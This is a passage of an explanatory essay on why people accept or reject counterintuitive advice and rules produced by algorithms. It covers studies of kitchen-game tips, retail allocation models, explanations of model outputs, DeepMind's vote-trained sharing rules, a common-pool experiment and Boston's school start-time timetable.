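A finance ministry could try to teach its economists what a system like the AI Economist had found out about taxes, the way Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters, but it would need dozens of tax problems with known answers. Real economies don't supply these, because tax reforms are rare and their effects are slow to appear. A simulation could supply thousands, but the economists might then become very good at predicting which rates the system would choose without learning anything about real taxpayers.

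Smaller, more frequent policy decisions are more like chess. A city with 500 sets of traffic lights can change the timing at a few of them every week and measure the queues. After a year, its engineers may have a feel for which odd-looking timings work. This would be similar to what Go professionals did with their programs at home.

But the drivers would not share the engineers' understanding. Ordinary people in the network experiment learned a strategy that can be stated in one sentence, and they could see from the scores that it worked. A measure that is good only because of some detail, like the pawn on h6, is much harder to teach. Most citizens would have to trust that the experts had understood it. The experts could give them some reason to by predicting publicly where the measure will work and where it will fail, so that everyone can check the predictions against the results.

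## Workers given advice that contradicts their experience

The grandmasters knew AlphaZero was stronger than they were and had come to learn from it. Workers more often receive a rule without knowing who or what devised it, and they compare it with what the job has taught them. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) describes a computer game in which players learn a sensible habit and then get correct advice to do the opposite.

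### A kitchen that loses its chef

The player manages a kitchen that has to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. For each burger, somebody has to chop the meat, cook it and plate it, in that order. The workers do one job at a time and differ in speed:

| | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 step | 4 steps | 6 steps |
| Sous-chef | 2 steps | 8 steps | 2 steps |
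| Server | 3 steps | 12 steps | 1 step |

Players learn these numbers only by assigning jobs and seeing how long each worker takes. With all three workers, the best possible time is 20 steps. The server should never cook, even if that means standing idle until there is a burger to plate.

After two rounds the chef goes on holiday, and the player has to make the same four burgers with the other two workers. The best possible time is now 34 steps, and the server has to cook two of the burgers to reach it. This looks wasteful because the sous-chef cooks much faster. If the sous-chef cooks three burgers and the server one, the sous-chef spends 24 steps cooking and the server 12. If they cook two each, the sous-chef spends 16 steps and the server 24. The longer stretch of cooking is 24 steps either way, but cooking two each frees eight of the sous-chef's steps. In the best plan, the sous-chef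 uses that time to chop three of the four burgers and plate two.

### How the algorithm chose its tip

The full strategy for the kitchen without a chef has eight parts, which is too much to tell a player between rounds. In early trials, players couldn't even put combinations of tips into practice. Bastani and colleagues therefore wanted the single short rule that would help most, and they found it in four steps:

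1. They recorded every decision of 172 people who played without tips.
2. They trained a neural network to play well by reinforcement learning. From its play they estimated Q(s, a), the score that a player can still expect after taking action a in situation s and playing well from then on. Each time step costs one point, so a higher Q means a faster kitchen.
3. They listed possible tips of a simple form, which give one worker one job a certain number of times.
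4. They took the recorded games of the slowest quarter of players and, wherever a tip applied, replaced the player's action with the tip's. The tip that raised the total Q most was the winner.

The algorithm picks the tip ρ that maximises (1/k) Σᵢ Σₜ Q(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ ⊕ ρ), where k is the number of recorded games, sᵢₜ is the situation at step t of game i, and aᵢₜ ⊕ ρ is the player's action at that step, or the tip's action where the tip replaces it.

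The winner was "Server should cook twice", with an estimated saving of 2.32 steps. Bastani and colleagues also tried a simpler algorithm that looked for actions the best strategy takes often, whether or not they matter much. It chose "Sous-chef should plate twice", which is also part of the best plan, but plating comes at the end, when it is too late to save much time.

The formula does not account for the fact that a player who follows the tip will reach situations that the recorded players never reached. Bastani and colleagues found little sign of such a shift in their game. For a street closure, the same omission would mean ignoring the drivers' change of route, which is the reason the closure works.

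### What 1,011 players did with the advice

The researchers then recruited 1,011 new players online, paid them bonuses for fast rounds and assigned them at random to four groups. Everyone played two rounds with the chef, then four without. During those four rounds, one group saw the algorithm's tip, another saw the simpler algorithm's tip and a third saw no tip. The fourth group saw "Server should cook once", the 172 earlier players' favourite from a list that included the correct tip. Nobody learned where a tip came from, so distrust of machines cannot explain why players ignored the algorithm's tip.

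| Tip | Average steps in the last round |
|---|---|
| Server should cook twice (algorithm) | 37.1 |
| Server should cook once (earlier players) | 37.6 |
| No tip | 37.8 |
| Sous-chef should plate twice (simpler algorithm) | 38.4 |

In the last round, 19% of players who saw the algorithm's tip reached the best possible time of 34 steps, compared with under 1% in every other group. This comparison overstates the advantage, because players who followed the tip "Server should cook once" could not finish in 34 steps. Lee and Sinchaisri point out in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* that these players could still finish in 35. On average, the correct tip saved about 0.7 steps compared with no tip, a statistically solid but small difference of roughly 2%. The plating tip was also true, but players who saw it did worse than players with no advice.

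Most players ignored the correct tip at first. Lee and Sinchaisri report compliance of 24% to 48% for that tip, compared with 83% to 88% for the earlier players' tip. Compliance with the correct tip more than doubled over the four rounds but remained lower than compliance with the earlier players' tip.

Players with no tip had the server cook once about as often as players following the earlier players' tip, so persuasion does not explain that tip's popularity. Bastani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people resist tips that describe a counterintuitive best strategy, but the tips they accept readily may only tell them to do what they would have done anyway. The better tip still produced better results on average, though only about half as many people followed it. It might not have done so if only one player in 20 had followed it. The algorithm did not account for uptake when it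 chose a tip, because uptake is hard to predict before anyone has seen the tip.

Players who saw the correct tip also began to follow parts of the best plan they had not been told about, such as having the server chop only once. Bastani and colleagues take this as evidence that players combined the tip with their own experience. The players may have understood the plan, but a server who spends 24 steps cooking has little time left to chop, so they could have followed some of it without understanding it.

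### Why players turned the tip down

Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of 247 players who had seen the correct tip. Some treated it as a rule they had to obey, and others as a hint to use the server more. Many ignored it at first because the server was so slow. One wrote that the tip "basically went against everything I was taught, but I tried it."

The round-by-round records show that players who tried the tip got very different results. One player ignored it for two rounds and took 38 steps each time, then followed it and finished in 34 twice. Another followed it at once, needed 41 steps, gave up on it and took 38 in every later round. A third had the server cook twice in three rounds in a row and never got below 40. The tip only saves steps if the player also rearranges the chopping and plating, and the second and third players hadn't found out how.

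A follow-up with 60 new players supports this. About two thirds said the tip felt counterintuitive. Before the first round without the chef, these players were not significantly less willing than others to follow it, but from the second round on they were. So were players who said the tip was hard to carry out or had led to bad results. Until the last two rounds, players' intention to follow the tip had no significant connection with whether they followed it. The sample is too small to settle which of these obstacles matters most, and the study shows only that they are correlated with reluctance.

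A city may find it hard to judge a strange measure by trying it out. A month-long street closure may fail because it is a bad idea, or because the bus company still runs its old timetable and drivers still queue where they always did. A council may get only one attempt, whereas the kitchen players had four and a clock that showed the result within minutes. The people who lose time during the council's trial can also vote.

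But the players' instinct had been correct in the kitchen where they learned it, and only became wrong when the chef left. Bastani and colleagues asked other players, who had only ever worked with the chef, to imagine the kitchen without one and choose the best tip. Their favourite was that the server shouldn't cook at all. Players who had worked without the chef preferred the tip that the server should cook once, which was closer to the truth but still wrong. An official who finds a proposal absurd can ask what has changed since they gained the experience behind that judgment. For example, the head of a school service may be right, after twenty years' work, that a timetable can't succeed, but that experience may no longer apply if half the pupils have since moved.

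### A readable model that staff overruled

The kitchen tips were easy to read but came without reasons. A field experiment at Tapestry, a New York company that then owned the fashion brands Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, suggests that showing people how a system arrived at strange advice does not make them accept it more often.

Tapestry's allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop, where sending too few handbags means running out and sending too many leaves bags unsold. In the study described in Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, allocators received recommendations based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales for half of the decisions. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. Recommendations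 from both methods conflicted with what the allocators first thought.

A weighted average is easy to check. Suppose a shop sells 10, 12 and then 20 bags over three weeks, and the weeks are given weights of one, two and three. The average is (10 + 24 + 60) / 6, or about 16. An allocator who sees this calculation may decide that the jump to 20 is the start of a trend and send 25 bags instead. The machine-learning model might also predict 16, but its calculation would be harder to dispute.

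DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* that allocators accepted an opaque model's recommendations more often than a readable model's. They also did better with the opaque model, although the two models performed at a similar level. When allocators overruled the readable model, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less money.

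To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the allocation decisions. The researchers give two explanations. One, which they call overconfident troubleshooting, is that allocators believed they understood the causes better than they did. When the readable model recommended something odd, allocators made up a story about how its inputs had led to the result, found a fault in the story and changed the number. The other explanation is trust in colleagues. Respected allocators had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and the others took this as a sign that it was sound.

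The experiment cannot show how much each of these mattered, because the two models differed in several ways. The opaque model was hard to question and had the colleagues' backing, and the researchers credit the combination. It also used more information. An allocator could reasonably think that the other model's three-week average would miss an approaching holiday, an objection that did not apply to the opaque model. A cleaner test would give everyone the same recommendations from the same model but show only some people how it works.

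The result also doesn't mean that hiding a model's workings leads to better decisions in general. At Tapestry, the advice was good enough that interfering with it did harm on average, and the allocators often mistakenly thought they knew something relevant that was missing from the model. The people who read the pneumonia model caught the asthma error because they did have such knowledge.

### Distrust of the machine and dislike of the advice

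Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to accept recommendations from algorithms. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* notes that it can be conscious or unconscious. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, one cause is that people punish an algorithm's mistake more severely than the same mistake by a person, and the reluctance grows when the consequences are serious.

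The same article describes an experiment that separates distrust of the adviser from dislike of the advice. The 363 participants, all business students, played hosts renting out a room. They knew that similar rooms had rented for $110 to $170 a night, and each set a price. An adviser, either human or AI, then recommended a higher price to some and a lower one to others. Every recommendation would have raised the host's expected income.

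A recommendation to charge less can raise a host's average income if it makes a booking more likely. For example, a hypothetical room at $150 with a 60% chance of being booked brings in an average of $90 a night, while the same room at $120 with an 85% chance brings in $102. But hosts who were told to lower their price were significantly less likely to agree than hosts who were told to raise it. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, because people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and a lower price feels like a loss while a better chance of a booking is hard to feel.

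The students were somewhat more likely to accept advice from the AI than from a human. They mainly resisted the content of the advice, as people in the kitchen must have, since nobody there knew its source. A government that puts a human minister's name on a strange measure to win people over may therefore be addressing the wrong problem.

Only half of the students asked for an explanation, even though they could get one before making their final decision. They asked the AI for one less often than they asked the human adviser, and many who got an explanation kept their original price.

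### Explanations that people like but do not use

Explanations should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, rather than accept more advice overall. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings has this effect. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs predicted its output better than others did, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them. An overseer might similarly describe a tax model correctly but miss that it had recommended an absurd rate.

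*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, by Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), found no effect of explanations on acceptance. At a German hospital, four nurses and 12 ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, tried out a prototype that suggests changes to a ward's plan. Each person judged six suggestions with explanations and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the suggestions with explanations and 4.44 of those without, and their confidence in their decisions barely differed.

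They still liked the explanations. Of 49 comments on them, 32 were positive and four negative. But eye-tracking glasses showed that when explanations were present, the median share of attention people gave to the shift plan itself fell from 71% to 64%, while they gave a larger share to the list of suggestions. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people, who relied on them instead of checking. The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing", so they gave people little to evaluate. A study of 16 people could also have missed a modest effect on acceptance, and fuller explanations might have had a larger effect.

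The prototype also forecast how many nurses a ward would need, and the researchers tested a display of how uncertain these forecasts were. An overseer should know this when deciding how much weight to give a system. However, people often thought the day with the highest forecast was the most uncertain, when they should have looked at the width of the band around the line. A short note on how to read the display didn't correct this mistake, and average confidence fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

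### What an explanation cannot add

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a mathematical reason why such results are so mixed. They separate three things that a person might understand when a model answers a question about some case X:

- the true answer, Y = f(X)
- the model's answer, Ŷ = g(X)
- whether the model is wrong, meaning that Y and Ŷ differ

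People making a decision want to know the true answer, or at least whether the model is wrong. But the usual explanations, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most, are calculated from the model. Chen and colleagues prove that once people have seen the model's answer, such explanations cannot help them better understand the true answer or the model's errors unless they have some intuitions about the task.

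In the proof, the explanation E depends only on the case X and the model g, so it adds no information about the truth Y for anyone who already has both: P(Y | X, g, E) = P(Y | X, g). The proof also assumes that the model gives the best answer it can, leaving no unused knowledge for the explanation to reveal. It follows that if a person has no intuitions about the task, the person and the model together cannot do better than whichever of them does better alone.

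Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who doesn't understand human language and has to sort articles by topic. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article the model has filed under sports. The alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with sports, and may get better at predicting what the model will do. But it still can't tell whether the model is right, which someone who knows what basketball is can see at once.

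Intuitions let people assess whether a model used relevant information sensibly. If an explanation shows that a model predicted reoffending from a person's race, a judge has reason to distrust the prediction. Doctors could reject the asthma rule in the same way.

Counterintuitive advice is hard to judge because people's intuitions may be wrong about the very point it addresses. Chen and colleagues give an example from a collection of hotel reviews, some of them fakes that researchers had paid people to write about hotels in Chicago. A model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The cue was useful because people who invent a stay rarely name a particular street or neighbourhood, so they name the city instead. Most people would still take the cue as proof that the model was wrong, since honest guests mention the city too.

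An explanation that only highlights "Chicago" therefore gives people a reason to reject a good prediction, and it would look just as suspicious if the cue were an accident of the data. People's intuitions likewise count against a measure that looks bad, whether or not it is good. An explanation calculated from the model may give them more to object to without helping them tell whether the measure is good.

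In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues sometimes disguised the information so that participants could not apply their intuitions. These participants agreed with the model more often than those who could. Participants who could use their intuitions agreed more when the explanation matched those intuitions. Chen and colleagues describe this as support for the importance of intuition rather than as a test of the theorem.

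The theorem applies to a single case and a person whose intuitions don't change. Intuitions can change, though. Some of the kitchen players learned something about the kitchen from the clock that they couldn't have learned from any description of the algorithm. Learning why fake reviewers write "Chicago" can also change a person's intuitions, but somebody has to supply that reason from knowledge of how people lie. Chen and colleagues also suggest adding a record of the model's errors to its explanations, for example by saying that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" weighs heavily in its prediction. A reader could use that figure without any theory of fake reviews.

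Suppose an AI system advises a city to remove a third of its bus stops to attract more passengers. An explanation that names the distance between stops as the main factor will not persuade a councillor who thinks fewer stops mean fewer passengers. A more helpful explanation is that a bus with fewer stops finishes its route sooner, so the same number of buses can run more often. The councillor can check this by timing buses, and can ask how many passengers would no longer manage the walk to a stop. If nobody can give such a reason, the city could still look at how the system's advice on bus stops has worked elsewhere, provided enough cities have tried it.

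## AI-designed rules for sharing money, put to a vote

Unlike players in the kitchen game, who could ignore a tip they disliked, a voter may have to live under a rule she dislikes. To judge the rule beforehand, she has to predict how everyone else will respond to it. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) argue in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* that people predict these responses badly and therefore vote for bad policies. In their laboratory experiment, a majority voted against rules that would have earned them more money.

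### Why voters reject a charge that would make them richer

Participants played a two-person game for money and voted on whether to change its rules. The original game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither is selfish than if both are. Under the new rules, players paid for either action, but more for the selfish one.

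An invented example has the same structure. Two farmers share a well, and each can pump lightly or heavily. The village council proposes to charge 1 for pumping lightly and 6 for pumping heavily, and to spend the money elsewhere. The table gives one farmer's income.

| | Neighbour pumps lightly | Neighbour pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| No charge, farmer pumps lightly | 10 | 3 |
| No charge, farmer pumps heavily | 13 | 5 |
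| Charge, farmer pumps lightly | 9 | 2 |
| Charge, farmer pumps heavily | 7 | −1 |

Without the charge, each farmer earns more by pumping heavily whatever the neighbour does, so both do it and earn 5. The charge makes pumping lightly the better choice whatever the neighbour does, so both earn 9. But the charge looks like a pure loss because it lowers every number in the table.

A farmer who assumes that nobody will change their behaviour expects her income to fall from 5 to −1 and votes no. A more thoughtful farmer realises that she will pump lightly herself, but if she thinks her neighbour will carry on as before, she expects to earn 2 and still votes no. If q is the chance that her neighbour will also pump lightly, she expects to earn 9q + 2(1 − q), which exceeds 5 only when q is above 3/7, or about 43%.

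Dal Bó and colleagues found that participants systematically underestimated how much new rules would change other people's behaviour, and that this caused them to vote for the worse rules. The same mistake makes some harmful changes popular. Abolishing the farmers' charge would at first raise each farmer's income from 9 to 10, but then both would go back to pumping heavily and earn 5. Participants also voted for changes of this kind.

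Explaining how the charge works may not persuade the thoughtful farmer, who already understands how it affects her own choice. She needs a reason to believe that her neighbour will respond. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, tried changing the measure instead of the voter's beliefs. Their participants chose between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would leave people better off. When the reform was a tax on harmful behaviour, only 27.5% voted for it. Support rose to 41.7% when the researchers added what they call priority incentives, and to 70% when the reform used only these incentives. The difference came mostly from participants with the bias.

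Priority incentives make a reform attractive even to people who expect others not to change their behaviour. For example, the council could drop the charge and give a farmer who pumps lightly first claim on the water whenever the other pumps heavily. The light pumper would then earn 8 and the heavy pumper 6. A farmer who expects her neighbour to keep pumping heavily would earn 8 instead of 5 under the reform, so she votes yes. Both then pump lightly and earn 10, and neither uses the priority.

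A good measure can therefore win votes without anyone correcting the voters' mistake. But the same mistake also leads voters to favor bad measures, so a system that designs rules to win votes could exploit it.

### A sharing rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI system at DeepMind to win votes in an investment game. Four players play ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number (2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group). Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and a referee shares it out.

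There are three standard ways to do this:

- **Equal shares:** each player receives a quarter of the fund.
- **Pay by amount:** each player receives 1.6 times what they put in.
- **Pay by fraction:** players receive money according to the fraction of their coins they put in, so giving 4 coins out of 4 earns twice as much as giving 5 out of 10.

Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and the other three players each put in all 4 of their coins. The fund of 17 coins grows to 27.2.

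| Rule | Rich player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Pay by amount | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Pay by fraction | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. Pay by amount encouraged people to contribute but left large inequalities. Under pay by fraction, poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the rich player in the example ends the round with 8.9 coins, compared with 10 if they had contributed nothing. When the others had only 2 or 4 coins, rich players did not learn to contribute more under this rule, which left less to share.

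There are too many possible rules to test on people, so the researchers trained their system on simulated players:

1. They collected about 4,000 records of people playing under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people by predicting a player's next contribution from what everyone had put in and received so far.
3. They gave the simulated players votes. In the earlier games, people had mainly voted for the rule that paid them more relative to their starting coins. If a player's payouts divided by their starting coins add up to A under one rule and B under another, the simulated player votes for the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(A − B))).
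4. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that shares out the fund, rewarding it for simulated votes won against pay by fraction. They chose that opponent because it had won a simulated tournament among many mixtures of the standard rules.
5. They tested the result on new people, added those games to the data and repeated the process.

The voting formula makes a coin count for more when it goes to a poorer player. A player who starts with 4 coins has a 67% chance of voting for a rule that gives them two extra coins over a whole game, while a player who starts with 10 has only a 57% chance.

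The resulting rule was close to pay by fraction, except that players who put in less than about half their coins received almost nothing. It favours players who start with less and also punishes freeloaders, and Koster and colleagues note that it combines ideas from across the political spectrum. They gave the system no memory of earlier rounds, so its decisions depended only on the current round and they could draw the whole rule as a two-dimensional chart.

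### How people voted

Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order. The players then voted on which rule to use for a few more rounds, again for money.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% (513 of 776) |
| Pay by amount | 60.8% (450 of 740) |
| Pay by fraction | 54.5% (951 of 1,744) |

The last result varied with how many coins players started with. According to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the AI's rule won 64.5% of votes against the "pay by fraction" rule when everyone started with 10 coins, but only 43.5% when the three poorer players started with 2.

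The researchers also trained a second system on simulated players that, instead of imitating people, knew the rule exactly and adjusted their contributions each round to increase their own earnings. When starting coins were unequal, this system paid mainly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes, and neglected the rich one. But when people played under its rule, the rich player quickly stopped contributing. This left less money for everyone, including the poorer players, and 57.2% of 736 people preferred the first system's rule. When starting coins were equal, there was no rich player to discourage from contributing, and the two rules did about equally well.

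The second system's rule failed for much the same reason that the voters in the first experiment went wrong. Both relied on poor forecasts of how other people would respond. The AI Economist's simulated taxpayers were also self-interested, so its tax schedules might fail in the same way with real taxpayers.

People did no better as designers. The researchers recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. When the rich player had 10 coins and the others had 4, 62.4% of players voted for the AI's rule over the human referee, according to Koster and colleagues (63.3% in the preprint). The human referees were more reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had. They had practised on three simulated games, compared with about five million for the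 AI, but they also had a lifetime's experience of what people consider fair.

### A vote on results

Players voted after playing under both rules, so unlike the farmers, they had just seen how others responded and did not have to predict it. They also mostly voted for their own benefit. In a questionnaire, the best predictor by far of a player's vote was which referee they thought would make them personally better off.

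Nobody told the players which referee was the AI or explained either rule in words. The votes therefore show that people can choose a rule by its results without an explanation. A government could use this by letting people try a measure before they vote on it, as Stockholm did with its road charge.

The study cannot show that people will accept a rule that strikes them as wrong. The AI was trained to win votes, so it learned to avoid rules that people would dislike after trying them. Its rule might still have put people off at first, since a player who puts in 4 of 10 coins and gets almost nothing back could easily feel cheated. But the researchers did not ask anyone to judge the rule from a description.

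A rule that wins votes isn't necessarily good for everyone. The poorer players in this game always outnumbered the rich one, so training the AI to win votes favored rules that benefited them. In a society where the worst-off are a minority, the same training could produce a rule that neglects them. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest building protections for minorities into the training goal, much as laws protect them in a democracy. They present their method as a way to find policies for people to consider, and reject the idea that AI should govern.

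### A common pool and an AI trained for total earnings

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the AI system's goal was to maximise the players' total earnings, whether or not they liked the rule. Four players share a field that starts with 200 flowers, the most it can hold. A manager, either an AI system or a fixed rule, divides the flowers among the players. Each player keeps some as earnings and returns the rest. The returned flowers grow by 40% and go back into the field, up to its limit. If the field empties, the game is effectively over.

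The players can sustain a full field forever if they keep 29% of what they receive, because growth replaces what they keep. But any player can earn more for a while by keeping more and letting the others replenish the field.

In the first experiment, 640 people in 160 groups played 40 rounds without knowing how many there would be. When the manager gave everyone an equal share, 5% of games lasted to the end. When it shared the flowers in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, 60% lasted, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so had nothing to return and could never rejoin. An equal mix of the two rules kept 30% of games going to the end.

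With the AI manager, 65% of games lasted, and in 55% of these all four players were still taking part. Total earnings were about 150% higher than under proportional sharing, the best of the fixed rules. Earnings were also more equal, although nobody had trained the system to seek equality. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under proportional sharing.

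The researchers studied the AI manager's decisions to find out why it did so well. It shared the flowers fairly equally when the field was full, but when the field was low it favoured players who returned a lot. It often cut players off for one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a generous offer.

An account like this could be plausible but wrong, so the researchers tested part of it. The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated games in which they gave the system false figures for the size of the field. The system behaved much like the proportional rule when the figure was 90% too low, and shared more equally when it was too high. This is good evidence that the system's decisions depended on the size of the field.

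### A simpler rule that people preferred

The AI manager was still hard to explain, because its network remembered earlier rounds and combined them in complicated ways. Koster and colleagues therefore wrote a simpler rule based on what they had learned. If the field holds R flowers, the manager shares out a portion w = (R/200)^22 equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned last time. Player i receives

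w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × cᵢ/C,

where cᵢ is what that player returned in the previous round and C is what all four returned together. The researchers chose the exponent 22 by testing many values on simulated players. Because it is so high, the rule becomes strict as soon as the field is a little below full:

| Flowers in the field | Portion shared equally | Flowers for a player who returned nothing |
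|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.1 |

Players can return only whole flowers, so a player who receives less than one cannot return anything. Freeloaders therefore cannot take part until the others have almost refilled the field, when they receive enough to start returning flowers again.

In a second experiment with new players, total earnings were higher under both the simple rule and the AI manager than under proportional sharing, with no significant difference between the two. Earnings were most equal under the simple rule. The researchers then trained a new version of the AI on much more data and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. The new AI produced higher total earnings, but earnings were again more equal under the simple rule.

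Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were keener to play under it again. Each person answered a questionnaire about only the one manager they had played with, so nobody compared the two directly or voted.

Players under the simple rule had also read a short account of how it worked, while players under the AI had read only that it aimed to earn everyone as much money as possible. People may have liked the simple rule because it came with an explanation, was more equal, or behaved more predictably. Koster and colleagues also found that the AI managers sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which could have seemed unfair even with an explanation. Giving both groups the same vague description would have shown how much the explanation mattered.

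The explanation of the simple rule was incomplete. Players were told that the manager would tend to give flowers to everyone when the field held a lot of them. A player might well think that 150 out of 200 is a lot, but at that level the rule gives freeloaders almost nothing. Someone could therefore read the explanation, approve of the rule and still be wrong about what it would do.

The players' preference does not necessarily contradict the experiment at Tapestry, where allocators overruled a model they could read more often than one they could not. Unlike the allocators, the players had no power to overrule the manager. People who live under a readable rule may like it even if the people who administer it are tempted to interfere.

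In a final experiment, the researchers checked whether their results depended on players' inexperience or on the timing and payment of the games. Groups played three games in a row, either with the new AI manager or with proportional sharing. The proportional groups learned from their instructions that keeping 29% would sustain the field for ever, but also that an individual could earn more by keeping more. Their total earnings fell from the first game to the third, so knowing what would be good for the group was not enough to make people do it. The AI's groups cooperated better with practice and their total earnings rose, though nobody had told them how the AI made its decisions.

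### From an AI's policy to a rule people can read

Researchers have since applied the approach more widely. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that uses AI to design auctions and taxes. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates a network of many overlapping pools in which some players have far more connections than others. Cooperation collapsed under equal sharing, while only about half the players cooperated under proportional sharing and nearly all did under a trained AI planner.

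Oin and colleagues also replaced the planner with simpler rules. One rule, which accounts for how many connections each player has, performs almost as well as the planner in networks where those numbers differ widely. No people took part, so the study can't show whether anyone would like the rules, but it suggests that the success with the flower field was not a fluke of one small game.

An overseer who adopts a simple rule like this does not need to check whether an explanation of it is faithful, because the rule itself determines who gets what. But the rule only resembles the AI's policy, so it has to be tested separately, as the flower rule was. Some policies may have no good short version. AlphaZero's queen trade, for example, depended on the position of a single pawn.

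Even a simple rule needs the support of people who have not tried it. Suppose a fishing port gave every boat an equal quota when fish stocks were nearly full, and rewarded restraint when they were low. Skippers who had held back when stocks were low might object to sharing equally with those who had not. They would be right that freeloaders regain an equal share under this rule. They would see why it might be worth having only if they believed that those freeloaders would hold back the next time stocks fell.

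## A school timetable rejected in Boston and a road charge accepted in Stockholm

In December 2017, parents in Boston saw a new timetable that a computer program had helped to produce for the city's 125 public schools. They had to imagine what life under it would be like, and many of them hated it. The district withdrew it before it took effect. In 2006, Stockholm had run an unpopular road charge for seven months, switched it off and then let residents vote on whether to bring it back. People designed that charge without AI, but it shows what can happen when the public lives with a measure before judging it.

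### One bus, three schools

A Boston school bus can serve up to three schools each morning because the schools start at different times, roughly 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. If every school started at 8:30, each bus could serve only one. Transport already took more than a tenth of the district's $1 billion budget. Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that the district had tried for decades to improve start times without tripling its costs.

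Some schools therefore have to start early, and in 2017 these were mostly schools for teenagers. Puberty shifts the body clock later, so teenagers struggle to fall asleep early enough for a 7:30 start. If they start later, younger children have to take the early buses instead.

Boston's old school start times had few merits. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin explain in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019) that a 1990 policy required groups of schools to swap start times every five years, but nobody enforced it and most schools kept their 1990 times. Poorer high-school pupils tended to start earlier than others.

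Bertsimas and his two doctoral students at MIT wrote the program. People state the goals, and it searches for a timetable that meets them. Unlike AlphaZero, it does not learn from experience. To estimate transport costs, it assigns a cost c(S, t, S′, t′) to every pair of schools, S and S′, with every pair of start times, t and t′. This cost is low if a bus can finish a trip for one school and soon begin a trip for the other. The transport cost of a timetable is the sum of c over all pairs of schools, and the program can weigh this against other goals.

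The program cannot check every timetable, so it starts with one and improves it step by step. It picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while the rest stay fixed, and repeats this with other schools until nothing improves. In tests on invented districts, Bertsimas and colleagues found that changing one school at a time worked nearly as well as anything else, if they ran the search from several starting points. Such a search stops when moving any single school would bring no gain. If parents then ask to move only their own school back, that change cannot improve the timetable by the program's measure and may make it worse for others.

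According to Ito, the goals for Boston included better sleep for teenagers, getting young children home before dark, support for pupils with special needs, lower costs and a fairer distribution of start times. The proposed timetable did well on these measures. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* reports that the share of secondary pupils (grades 7 to 12) starting after 8:00 would have risen from 27% to over 94%, and that the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would have fallen from 33% to 15%.

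The new start times would also have been fairer between racial groups. Under the old timetable, the popular slot between 8:00 and 9:00 was the most common one only for white pupils, and only 39% of them had it. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, reports that about 54% of pupils in each major group would have started in that slot under the new timetable.

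To achieve this, 84% of schools would have had to change their times. Some young children would have moved from a 9:30 start to 7:15, and some school days would have ended at 1:15. The office of Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, counted 17 elementary schools whose start time would have moved by two hours or more.

### From a unanimous vote to withdrawal

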